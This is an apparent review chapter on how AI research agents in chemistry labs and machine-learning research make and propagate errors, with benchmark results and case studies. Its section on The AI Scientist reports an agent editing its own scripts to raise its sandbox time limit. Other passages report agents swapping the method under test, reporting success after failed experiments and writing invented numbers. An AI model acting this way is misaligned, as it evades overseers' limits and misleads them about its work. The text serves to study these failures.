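nRMSE is not very sensitive to errors in small amounts, so a low score does not rule out a serious mistake. One vial in Experiment 4 holds four liquids, including roughly 1,500 µL of water and 100 µL of catalyst solution. If AutoLabs left out the catalyst and got everything else right, the root-mean-square error would be √(100² ÷ 4) = 50 µL. Dividing that by a range of about 1,400 µL gives an nRMSE of about 0.035. This is close to the best average in the study, 0.03, even though the reaction might barely run without the catalyst.

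Averaging over runs can also hide an occasional large error. Ten runs with an error of 0.03 each have the same average as nine perfect runs and one with an error of 0.30, but a laboratory would much prefer the first set. For safety, a count of the vials that fell outside a tolerance set by a chemist for each ingredient would be more useful.

The measure also does not cover heating, cooling and stirring, which Panapitiya and colleagues checked separately. AutoLabs did well when the request stated a value and badly when it did not. It almost never omitted the cooling step that the request specified in Experiment 4, but it omitted about half of the required cooling steps that the requests did not spell out.

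The preprint *AutoLabs* (2025) reported "near-expert procedural accuracy", based on a score above 0.89 for how well the steps matched the correct procedure. The journal version instead says that the procedures approach expert-written references on the benchmark. The later wording is safer because the score does not cover amounts.

### Tests with people and with the robot

The researchers then tested AutoLabs with three data scientists or software engineers who knew little about chemistry. Each worked through all five experiments, answering AutoLabs' questions. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, their procedures were less accurate than those from the automatic runs. Vague answers from a non-expert seem to have been worse than no answers. Because the users were told not to correct AutoLabs' mistakes unprompted, the test doesn't show whether non-experts can catch them.

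One systems engineer who knew the robot well could correct anything. In most experiments, the engineer's procedures had better steps and amounts than the automatic ones. In Experiment 3, AutoLabs initially left density out of its calculations but flagged the omission in its output table. The engineer noticed the flag, which they thought a non-expert might have missed, and AutoLabs recalculated the volumes.

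The engineer also missed some errors, mostly in routine settings, despite knowing that the task was to find them. AutoLabs left out stirring commands in Experiment 3, assigned caps and stirring speeds to the wrong plates in Experiment 4, and set a stirring speed of zero in Experiment 5. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that such details are easy to overlook when an expert is concentrating on the chemicals. One expert is too few to estimate how often reviewers miss such errors.

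The physical robot completed only Experiments 1 and 2. All five of the engineer's procedures loaded into the robot's software and ran in a simulation without moving the arms. The simulation confirms that the robot can follow the instructions, but it does not check whether the amounts are correct, so a file would pass whether it dispensed 1 µL of stock or 100 µL. Panapitiya and colleagues report no chemical analysis of the samples that the robot did make, so the evidence on amounts comes from comparing written procedures.

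### Which errors remain in newer models

GPT-4o and o3-mini are now old models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested current agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web and run its own code, and 46 without the web. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 under both conditions. Each agent had one attempt per problem under each condition, so small differences between scores mean little.

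Some of Astra's answers at first looked wrong because the human experts' solutions contained mistakes. AutoLabs' reference procedures had a milder version of this problem. In Experiment 3, AutoLabs scored poorly on step order until the researchers compared its steps with another equally valid order, which raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.93.

Faulty arithmetic is therefore no longer much of a concern with the best models, particularly when they can write code to do the calculations. Models also misread quantities less often now. Even o3-mini usually interpreted the 1% stock correctly, and a model that can solve these physics problems should rarely confuse a dilute solution with a pure one.

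These errors still occur, and reference material can evidently lead a model to use numbers from the wrong source. In one problem, Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper, although the prompt specified different data. It did not make this mistake without web access. Similarly, AILA copied sample values from retrieved code into the microscope's settings. Panapitiya and colleagues also gave AutoLabs three earlier procedures to consult, and its average nRMSE rose by 0.028 in one of two configurations.

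*TheoPhysEval* gives less direct evidence on units. The agents must have handled them well to score so highly, but these problems mostly ask for one final answer in a stated form. A laboratory agent has to pass quantities between several programs that may use different units. Ordinary software can prevent many unit errors by requiring a unit with every number and rejecting mismatches, so it makes little sense to wait for better models to fix them.

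Wrong arguments seem to be the most persistent of the four. *DrugCoding* (2026) compares a programming agent for drug discovery, also called DrugCoding, with two other current scientific agents, Claude Science and Rosalind Workbench. On one benchmark, DrugCoding failed eight evaluations, Claude Science 13 and Rosalind Workbench 15. No failure came from crashed code or a badly formed call. In two of DrugCoding's failures, four of Claude Science's and eight of Rosalind Workbench's, the agent chose the right tools in the right order but gave them wrong inputs. Many of these inputs were altered molecular strings, the lines of text that represent a molecule's structure. The strings are long, and a small change can produce a different but valid molecule, so a validity check in the receiving program would not catch the error.

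Better arithmetic also doesn't help an agent decide what to calculate. *TxBench-PP* (2026), a benchmark of early drug-testing data, includes a manual review of 1,834 failed runs. Of the failures in which reviewers could identify a scientific error, 71% came from an unsuitable method or a badly chosen cut-off. In one task, the data supported eight proteins as strong targets for a compound, but models kept all 33 with a reading above zero. The physics problems mostly avoid this difficulty because they specify the quantity to find.

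### How one error carries forward

In a long task, an agent builds each step on the last, so an early mistake can spoil later work that is otherwise correct. In *TheoPhysEval*, an agent running on the open-weight model GLM 5.3 made a sign error near the start of a set of linked problems, and the error spread through the set. This was the main reason GLM scored worse with web access (21 out of 50) than without it (26).

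The same thing can happen in drug research. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (BioPharma Dive), Mukherjee (2026) describes a chemistry agent that began with an ordinary question about whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile system. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee worries that a wrong answer can become the basis for the next decision and affect which tools the agent calls and what evidence it uses.

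An altered molecular string could start such a chain. Suppose an agent changes a character in the string and then searches a database of side effects. The database returns an accurate record for the wrong molecule. If that record contains no liver warning, the agent may keep a compound it should have dropped, and every later calculation will describe the wrong molecule.

*OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate scientific software, documents a similar case in more detail. Claude Opus 5 had to reconstruct the structure of the molecule archangiumide. It connected the atoms correctly but got part of their three-dimensional arrangement wrong. It then checked its answer by converting the structure into another format and back, and by recalculating the formula. Because these checks started from its own reconstruction, they mainly tested whether the answer was consistent with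 itself. The formula was right, because it doesn't depend on the arrangement, but the run scored zero. In a successful run of nearly the same length, the agent compared its work with the original source.

In *Crucible* (2026), a test of 14 models on chemistry research tasks, the most common error in the analysis stage was giving the correct formula but the wrong isomer, a molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement. Formula checks may miss many errors like this. AutoLabs' self-checks can also miss errors if the reviewing model misreads the request in the same way as the model that wrote the steps.

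*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of traces from research agents, includes 116 traces with at least one error. In 68.1% of these, the first error came at the first tool call. This figure partly reflects how the test software was set up, since an agent's first real action is usually a tool call, but an error that early can affect the rest of the run.

*Mozi* (2026), a design for drug-discovery agents, deals with this by dividing the work into stages and checking the results of each before the next begins. If an agent picks a form of a protein unrelated to the disease, hours of computing on possible drugs for it are wasted, however accurate the calculations. Checking the agent's choice after the first stage takes far less time than running a failed search.

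Some numerical errors need more attention than others. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), a study of biomedical agents, found that decisions changed when scores moved relative to a cut-off. A small error close to the cut-off can therefore change which experiment the agent runs, even though a large error far from it may change nothing. The study recommends recomputing doubtful scores before the agent commits to a decision. If the agent has already used a bad value, it should return to the state saved before it read that value. A robot cannot return a dispensed liquid to its bottle, so for a system like AutoLabs, amounts have to be checked before the file reaches the instrument.

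## Research agents tested on set workflows and on open-ended inquiry

AILA and AutoLabs mostly had to carry out procedures that people had already worked out. Much research is more open-ended. A chemist identifying an unknown solution, for example, has to guess what it contains, choose a test, and drop the guess if the result contradicts it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents handle both kinds of work in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains.

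Four of the domains involve set workflows: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalysis research, training machine-learning models to predict material properties, and operating an atomic force microscope, as AILA does. Three call for open-ended inquiry: identifying the ions in a solution, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, and inferring the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. Planning how to synthesise a molecule falls in between.

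The base models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download. Each ran in two scaffolds, ReAct and tool calling. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text, much as ChemCrow did. In tool calling, the model uses a built-in format to call tools and doesn't have to write out its reasoning.

### A simulation task and an ion task

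In the molecular simulation tasks, the agent predicts a property of a material using LAMMPS, a standard program that calculates how atoms move. In one task, the property is how fast atoms spread through molten silica. The agent finds the crystal structure, converts it to the right format, chooses a description of the forces between atoms, runs the simulation and reads the answer from the log. An answer within 20% of the target counts as correct. The easier version specifies the protocol, while the harder one lets the agent choose the settings.

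In the ion tasks, the agent has to name the positive ions in an unknown solution. It can add reagents, measure acidity, separate solids and do flame tests, but the sample is limited. Software calculates each result from thermodynamic data, so the result depends on what the agent mixes. The easiest version has three to five common candidate ions with distinct chemistry, while the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react similarly.

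No fixed procedure covers every case in the hardest version. For example, adding chloride produces a white solid if the solution contains either silver or lead. Adding ammonia can distinguish the two, because it dissolves silver chloride but leaves a solid if the metal is lead. The agent has to realise that both ions are still possible and think of a test that distinguishes them.

These are the average scores on complete tasks:

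| Base model and scaffold | Simulation, protocol given | Simulation, agent chooses settings | Ions, 3–5 candidates | Ions, 15 or more candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tool calling | 80% | 60% | 56% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReAct | 53% | 70% | 60% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, tool calling | 60% | 40% | 16% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ReAct | 7% | 0% | 16% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, tool calling | 13% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
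| GPT-4o, ReAct | 7% | 20% | 6% | 0% |

With tool calling, Claude's score fell from 80% on the guided simulations to 22% on the hardest ion tasks, and GPT-OSS's fell from 60% to 2%. With ReAct, however, Claude did slightly better on the easiest ion tasks than on the guided simulations. The simulation scores are less certain than the ion scores because there were only three guided tasks and two harder ones, with five attempts at each, while each ion score comes from 50 attempts.

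The split between workflow and inquiry only partly explains the results. Claude solved 73% of the circuit tasks, which count as inquiry, while every agent failed every attempt at the third level of the microscope tasks, which count as a workflow. The fourth and hardest microscope level seems closer to inquiry than to following a procedure, because it requires the agent to choose where to scan and to derive a mathematical relationship from the results.

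### Labelling the traces

To see how agents reached their answers, Ríos-García and colleagues also analysed 626 traces from the ReAct scaffold. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in each trace. The main labels were:

- Hypothesis: a claim that the agent might later have to revise, such as "the white solid is probably silver chloride".
- Test: an action that seeks information, such as adding ammonia.
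- Evidence: whatever a tool returns.
- Judgement: the agent's interpretation of the evidence.

Claude then went through each trace again and linked the labelled steps. For instance, it could link a hypothesis to the test that addressed it, or a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. An update is a link from a hypothesis to its revised version. Claude had to support every label and link with a quotation from the trace.

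Suppose an agent suspects that a solid is silver chloride, adds ammonia and sees that it doesn't dissolve. If the agent then writes that this rules out silver chloride and proposes lead instead, the trace contains a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement that contradicts the hypothesis, and an update. If the agent moves on without mentioning the solid again, the evidence isn't connected to any later step.

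Ordinary software searched the finished diagrams for patterns like these. It counted evidence as ignored if nothing later drew on it, and a hypothesis as an untested claim if no test addressed it.

### How often agents ignored evidence

Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and made untested claims in 53%. They revised a refuted hypothesis in 26% of traces and used several independent tests on the same hypothesis in only 7%.

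In one trace, Claude was trying to identify a compound and proposed an isopropyl ester. It simulated the spectrum of that molecule and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. Claude wrote that the compound wasn't an isopropyl ester. It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer and attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation.

Both percentages count traces, so a single unused result in a 40-step run is enough to put the whole trace in the 68%. Some traces contain no refutation, for example because the agent's first hypothesis was right, so the 26% is not the share of refuted hypotheses that agents revised.

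A better comparison is between traces with a revision after refutation and traces with a contradiction that the agent never resolved:

| Base model | Evidence ignored | Revision after refutation | Contradiction never resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 13% | 8% |

N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the study's authors, overstated the problem, at least for Claude, when he told Science News that even with clear contrary evidence, AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). More of Claude's traces show it revising its ideas than leaving a contradiction unresolved.

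Claude got the best scores overall but also ignored evidence in the most traces. This is probably because it made more tool calls than the other models, which gave it more results to leave unused. The rate of ignored evidence is therefore a poor way to choose between agents.

### Why ignored evidence does more harm in inquiry

Agents ignored evidence in 82% of workflow traces but only 60% of inquiry traces. This looks backwards, given that they did worse at inquiry.

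This is partly because the labelling rule counts everything a tool returns as evidence, including a list of files or a message that a file has been saved. Workflows produce a lot of this output, and often there is nothing to conclude from it. A set procedure also determines the next step regardless of the output, as long as the last step worked.

When a workflow goes wrong, the software often reports it. In one simulation, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file. The program later stopped with an error because all the atoms had disappeared, and GPT-4o attributed the error to the heating rate. It proposed six hypotheses during the run and revised none of them. Its reasoning was bad, but the error messages made the failure obvious.

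An ion task has no such signal, because the agent can always write down some list of ions, and a wrong list looks just like a right one. Only the test results distinguish silver from lead, so an agent that ignores the decisive result can only guess between them.

Some workflows fail less visibly. AutoLabs, for example, misread the 1% stock solution but still produced a valid robot file. Ignoring an odd measurement in that workflow could do as much harm as in an ion task.

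Ríos-García and colleagues also replayed steps from an earlier run and let an agent continue from there. In the machine-learning workflow, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve the success rate. In the ion and spectra tasks, the rate improved only if the agent received nearly the whole successful run. If it received most of a failed run, its success rate in those tasks fell to 12% or less, compared with at least 40% in the machine-learning workflow.

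Overseers may not gain much by handing a stalled investigation to a fresh agent if the new agent reads the old agent's reasoning and carries on from it. Giving it the measurements without the earlier conclusions might work better, though Ríos-García and colleagues didn't test this.

### Pass^k: succeeding every time

A laboratory that runs an agent unattended on a batch of samples needs it to be right every time. Pass^k measures this. It is the probability that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, then:

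Pass^k = pᵏ

An agent with a 50% success rate has a Pass^4, the probability that all four attempts succeed, of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so the same agent has a Pass@4 of about 94%. Pass@k is the more useful measure if someone can check the answers and keep the good one, which is often possible with computer code but harder when the solution is unknown.

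The formula works for a single task. It doesn't work for an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. Here are three agents that each succeed half the time on average over two tasks:

| Success rates on the two tasks | Average success | Average Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 33% |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 50% |

The last agent's Pass^k stays at 50% however many attempts it makes, because it always solves one task and never solves the other. Evaluators therefore have to calculate Pass^k for each task before averaging. As k grows, the average levels off at the share of tasks that the agent solves every time. A laboratory could safely give this agent the first task but not the second, and it couldn't rely on the 50/50 agent for either.

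In the ion and spectra domains, Pass^k fell below 5% within four to six attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard, this would correspond to a success rate of roughly 47% to 61% on each attempt. An agent that is right about half the time can therefore still almost never succeed on four to six attempts in a row.

The fall is steep partly because, for this experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues seem to have used only tasks on which agents succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time. This range excludes tasks that an agent always solves, which would have made the curve level off, as well as tasks that agents never solve. The result is good evidence that agents are erratic on tasks of middling difficulty, but it doesn't measure their reliability on the whole set.

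### The scaffold's 1.5% share

Ríos-García and colleagues built a statistical model to find out what determines whether an agent succeeds. Its inputs included the base model's knowledge and reasoning ability (both estimated from multiple-choice questions), the domain and difficulty of the task, the scaffold, and the level of detail in the tool descriptions. Of the variance in success that the statistical model explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, domain and difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

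They conclude that developers can't fix these failures by redesigning the scaffold alone and will probably have to train base models to reason better. In the position paper *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use the same two figures to argue that scaffolding leaves the underlying problems in place. The paper shares two authors with the study.

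The 1.5% can't support such a broad conclusion. A factor's share of the variance depends on how much the researchers varied it, and they tested only two scaffolds. Both run a simple loop and add each new message to a single history. When the history gets too long, both cut earlier tool results to 100 characters, which could itself make an agent lose track of evidence. Neither has a separate planner, a reviewer or a list of open hypotheses. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that the scores reflect what minimal scaffolds achieve, not what is possible in general.

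Some effects were also much larger than the average. GPT-OSS scored 0% on building catalyst surfaces with ReAct and 100% with tool calling. On predicting material properties, it scored 0% with ReAct and 80% with tool calling. Formatting is a likely reason, since 41% of GPT-OSS's traces contained malformed responses and the scaffolds couldn't repair them. Claude's scores mostly changed much less. The statistical model gives each scaffold a single effect across all three base models, so it can't represent a scaffold that greatly improves one model's scores but barely changes another's.

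The finding shows that switching between two simple loops won't make a capable model weigh evidence properly. Rewording the tool descriptions is also unlikely to help much when an agent ignores results, since the descriptions accounted for only 0.1%. The finding doesn't show whether a scaffold designed to manage hypotheses would help, but later work has tested this directly.

### Objections to the study

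The most obvious objection is that the scores in the tables above are out of date, since even the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. GPT-OSS-120B, another of the models tested, writes out reasoning before it answers, so Science News was not quite right to report that nobody had yet tried reasoning models on the benchmark. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a rule-guessing test of 12 models, reasoning models were generally better at testing their own hypotheses, though none came close to the best possible performance.

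A second objection is that a language model, Claude, labelled the traces, including its own. Three experts checked its labels on 25 traces and agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (92.6%). However, the experts seem to have reviewed labels Claude had already produced and marked nearly all of them correct. This kind of review is good for catching wrong labels but less reliable for finding missing ones.

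Evidence counts as "ignored" if it has no link, so a missing link could make an agent appear to ignore evidence that it had used. Claude had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of, and software deleted links of types that the rules didn't allow. The 68% is therefore probably too high, but it is hard to say by how much.

The third objection is that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which models, including current reasoning models, followed social biases without mentioning them in their reasoning. An agent might also use a test result without writing about it, or write about a result that had no effect on its answer.

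One of the study's examples seems to be the latter. Claude retrieved a list of 20 possible structures for a molecule, including the right one, and wrote that it was looking at the list. The structure it tried next has 16 carbon atoms, while every structure on the list has 18, so it can't have come from the list. The list is correctly labeled as ignored, but someone who skimmed the reasoning would have thought the agent was using it.

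### Newer models and a known cause

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) judge agents by the experiments they run and the diagnoses they submit, which avoids both the labelling problem and the problem of written reasoning. The researchers created simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could raise, lower or block genes and observe the effects. It then had to name the fault and propose a treatment to make the organism healthy again.

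The seven models tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but named the right fault in only 55% of them, so scoring recovery alone would have missed its diagnostic failures. A treatment can work without a correct diagnosis because changing one gene may compensate for a fault in another.

Gogleva and colleagues knew the true fault, so they could calculate which experiments would rule out the alternatives. Where such experiments existed, agents ran at least one in 91% of sessions but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. In one session, an agent ran three experiments that each counted against a particular gene, ran 14 more, and then named that gene as the cause.

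All seven models received the same experimental records, with different amounts of help to show where their reasoning broke down. When the models were given two possible causes and what each predicted for every experiment, they picked the right cause 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. So the models could find the decisive result in a long record and use it to pick the right cause, but they had trouble working out what each explanation implied.

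This supports the main finding of Ríos-García and colleagues but points to a different cause. An agent that appears to ignore a result may have read it without detecting that it contradicts the agent's hypothesis. A similar failure may explain why Cheng and colleagues' microscope agent kept pushing the jammed motor.

Even the models in this study are no longer the latest, and its organisms are much simpler than real ones. There is also some evidence that the best recent models can revise beliefs well. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models' stated beliefs with the correct answers under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

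new belief in a hypothesis ∝ old belief × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true

Suppose an agent thinks silver and lead are equally likely, and that a solid would stay undissolved in ammonia 5% of the time with silver and 95% of the time with lead. If the solid stays undissolved, the agent's belief in lead should rise from 50% to 95%. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally failed to update their beliefs this way when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models got the exact answer in the simpler cases, and came close in cases with no exact formula when they used code.

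The two results are consistent. In Filbry and colleagues' main test, a made-up world of protein classes, the rules define how likely each measurement is for each class. The rest is mostly calculation, which models now do very well. In an open-ended investigation, the agent has to work out for itself how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and Gogleva and colleagues' models did badly at this step.

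### Making agents record and revise their hypotheses

Several groups have built scaffolds that keep an agent's hypotheses in a structured record instead of scattered through its reasoning. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) describes an agent that must mark each hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive after its analyses. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) presents an add-on that also keeps a list of unexplained observations and gaps. Bisht and colleagues also recommend a lasting, revisable record of beliefs, though they doubt scaffolding can solve the problem.

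Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, describe one such agent, which records each hypothesis with a probability that it is true. The agent can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence, and software prevents it from declaring a hypothesis supported if the probability is below 80% or refuted if it is above 20%. The software never deletes an entry, so a researcher can see when and why the agent changed a probability.

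Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the agent that uses the registry with an ordinary planning agent on a question about crystal structures, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of the steps they counted on tests and none on updating beliefs, while the registry agent regularly updated its beliefs after new evidence. But the registry requires the agent to state a new probability whenever it attaches evidence, so this result mostly shows that the agent used the software as intended. They didn't test whether the registry agent's conclusions were more accurate.

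The agent also sets its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence. No hypothesis that it initially rated above 70% was refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that either the agent was good at spotting strong hypotheses or it didn't test its favourites very hard. Weaker models used the registry less. In one run, GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and ran its calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

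There is better evidence of improved results from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*. Their agent writes each hypothesis as a structural causal model, which is a diagram of what causes what, with an equation for each effect. The agent keeps several competing models and works in a cycle:

1. It looks for an experiment on which the models disagree most.
2. It writes down what each model predicts before running the experiment.
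3. It compares the predictions with the result and revises the models that were wrong.
4. It checks the revised models against all the earlier results and discards any that no longer fit.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. The success rate on a first attempt rose from 7% to 56% with GPT-5.5 as the base model, and from 2% to 38% with GPT-5.4. On simulated gene networks, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the complete network 77% of the time, up from 19%.

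These gains come from changing the scaffold while keeping the same base model, so they are strong evidence that the scaffold matters. The causal models and the way the agent chooses experiments both seem to help. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the causal models with hypotheses in ordinary prose, the agent's explanation score fell from 75% to 48%, slightly below the 52% of an agent without the system. The score fell about as much when experiments were chosen at random. An equation gives a definite prediction for each experiment, whereas a sentence such as "this gene affects growth" is compatible with many results. Gogleva and colleagues found that models were bad at making such definite predictions.

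The method is harder to apply where nobody can write the equations, and Zhao and colleagues tested it only in simulations. Real measurements are noisier, and an experiment may be inconclusive. Gogleva and colleagues showed models results that couldn't distinguish between two causes. The models recognised this only 30% to 53% of the time. When they didn't, they usually picked the cause whose prediction was numerically closer to the result. A hypothesis registry wouldn't prevent that mistake if the agent certifies its own evidence. The registry would list the inconclusive result as support, although a person or a separate program could then find the entry and check it against the measurement error.

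## The AI Scientist: an agent that runs machine-learning research

The AI Scientist is an agent that carries out machine-learning research, from the first idea to a finished paper. Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, built it with university researchers and presented the first version in *The AI Scientist* (2024). *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version.

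The AI Scientist runs all its experiments on a computer, so its mistakes can't damage lab equipment or samples. But it has changed the code that limits it, and other agents that work on code may be able to do the same.

### From an idea to a reviewed paper

In the template-based version, a person supplies a working program that trains a small model, and the agent builds on it in four phases:

1. Ideas: The base model proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis, an experimental plan and its own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and drops ideas that closely resemble published work.
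2. Experiments: The agent plans up to five experiments and changes the program using Aider, a coding assistant. If the program crashes, Aider receives the error message and writes a fix, up to four times per experiment. Each experiment can run for two hours.
3. Paper: The agent takes notes after each experiment. It then fills in a conference template section by section and searches for papers to cite.
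4. Review: The Automated Reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, writes five reviews and combines them into one decision.

The template-free version writes its own starting code and tries many variants of an experiment in parallel. A language model picks the most promising variant based on its results, training behaviour and plots, and the next variants build on that one. The system starts with a basic prototype, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and removes parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributes. Producing a paper takes anywhere from several hours to more than 15 hours.

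Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with the real ones at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an experiment at another conference, in which two committees judged the same papers.

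However, the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. The humans were more likely than the Automated Reviewer to reject a paper that the other committee had accepted. So the Automated Reviewer is a fairly weak filter against bad research, even though its overall accuracy matches a person's.

### The time limit that the agent could edit

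The developers ran the agent's code in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, with a fixed time limit on each run. They reported that The AI Scientist sometimes edited its own execution scripts, for example to change its time limit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces some of these edits.

The way the agent fixes errors helps explain this behaviour. Suppose an experiment needs three hours and the limit is two. The software stops the run and returns an error. The agent's task is to get the experiment to finish, and it has permission to edit the code. It could get rid of the error by making the experiment faster, which might be difficult, or by changing the limit from two hours to four.

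If the limit is in a file that the agent can edit, it looks much like a bug, because both are code that prevents the experiment from finishing. The agent doesn't need any motive beyond completing its task to remove the limit.

Human programmers also raise time limits when a slow program hits them, and often they are right to. They usually know whether a limit is a rough default or is meant to control computing costs, but an agent may not have that information unless its instructions include it. Including it would help but wouldn't guarantee that the agent obeys the limit.

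The sandbox's limits were "hardcoded", which only means that a programmer wrote the values into the code. A *hard limit* is a restriction that software or hardware enforces, whatever instructions the model receives. For example, a timer in a separate program that the agent can't edit could end every run after two hours, even if the agent rewrote its own scripts. In a laboratory, a maximum heating time stored in an editable file would be as easy to change as the sandbox's limits, and changing it could do more damage.

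### An independent test with twelve ideas

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the template-based version with GPT-4o as the base model. They asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They supplied two ideas of their own and a small program that predicts film ratings, and the agent proposed ten more ideas.

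Five of the 12 experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors that the agent could not fix. The other seven became papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. At most three of the 12 experiments therefore led to a paper with correct numbers, and even those experiments could still have been flawed.

The failed experiments wasted computing time, but their failure was obvious. An experiment that ran without errors posed a clearer danger. It concerned cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will perform. In the usual method, k-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into k parts, trains the model k times, tests it on a different part each time and averages the results. A variant, e-fold, uses fewer rounds to save energy.

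The agent planned to test e-fold with two, three, four and five rounds, but its code always used two. It also never reran the k-fold method for comparison. In its results, e-fold appeared to outperform k-fold, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design, since e-fold can only save energy. The agent missed this problem, which a researcher who knows the method would notice at once.

Another paper presented an energy-saving algorithm that cut training time from 116 seconds to 115 while using more memory. The paper didn't discuss whether the one-second difference was meaningful. The agent's literature search was also poor. It labelled all 12 ideas as novel, including well-known techniques, and its paper on e-fold cited none of the existing papers that use that name.

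The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers, but it overlooked their flawed results and missing sections. One of its common complaints was that the research used a single small dataset, which Beel and colleagues had supplied. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, so its rejection of the seven is weak evidence of their quality. The later Automated Reviewer instead leans toward accepting papers.

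The papers cost about $6 each in model fees and took about three and a half hours of human work. An expert would probably need a good part of that time to find the e-fold mistake, because it is in the code, not the text. Cheap papers with such errors could therefore put a heavy load on reviewers, a risk that Lu and colleagues also raise.

The test covered only one dataset, research topic and template, and its failure rates probably don't apply to agents with base models newer than GPT-4o. But Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations, weak methods and inaccurate citations among the later system's common failures.

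### Four research attempts and three failures

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a published paper. These problems persisted despite better base models and a different design. Six agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled planning and evaluation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Three of the four attempts failed during implementation or evaluation.

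One failed attempt involved a planning method that searches through possible future actions. When the training runs hit their time limit, the agent replaced the method with a much simpler, standard one. In a similar situation, The AI Scientist had changed the time limit. Both responses remove the error, but replacing the method is arguably worse for the research because the new experiment no longer tests the original idea. A hard time limit wouldn't prevent this and might even encourage it.

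The account calls this "implementation drift" and names five other recurring problems:

- The agents fell back on outdated software from their training data, even after instructions to use newer versions.
- They lost track of earlier decisions over long tasks, so some comparison runs used different settings from the ones in the plan.
- They reported success after experiments that had clearly failed.
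- They lacked practical knowledge. One agent chose a setting that was far too demanding for a six-hour limit on computing time.
- They had poor judgement about experimental design. They drew conclusions from single runs, for example.

In one case, the standard method an agent was using for comparison performed 95% below its published level. Something was almost certainly broken, but the agent went on to test its hypothesis anyway. Agents in Ríos-García and colleagues' study ignored evidence in a similar way.

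The fourth attempt succeeded. It initially aimed to detect attacks on a model's safeguards by checking whether the model's answers to the same prompt varied in meaning. The method didn't work, and the project turned to explaining why. Well-trained models refuse such prompts in nearly the same words each time, which the method counts as a sign of safety. The resulting paper was a borderline acceptance at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that requires an AI system as the main author and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

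People chose the ideas, gave the agents extra prompts during the experiments and toned down exaggerated claims in the paper. The last of these matters most for safety, because a person had to correct the problem of overstated success. The work was an estimated 95% autonomous, according to the account, but that percentage doesn't measure how important the remaining 5% was.

Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the list of problems is based on observation rather than counts. The account suggests that agents overstate success because their training rewards them for being agreeable. This is plausible, but none of the four attempts tested it.

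### How an agent gets a good score for bad research

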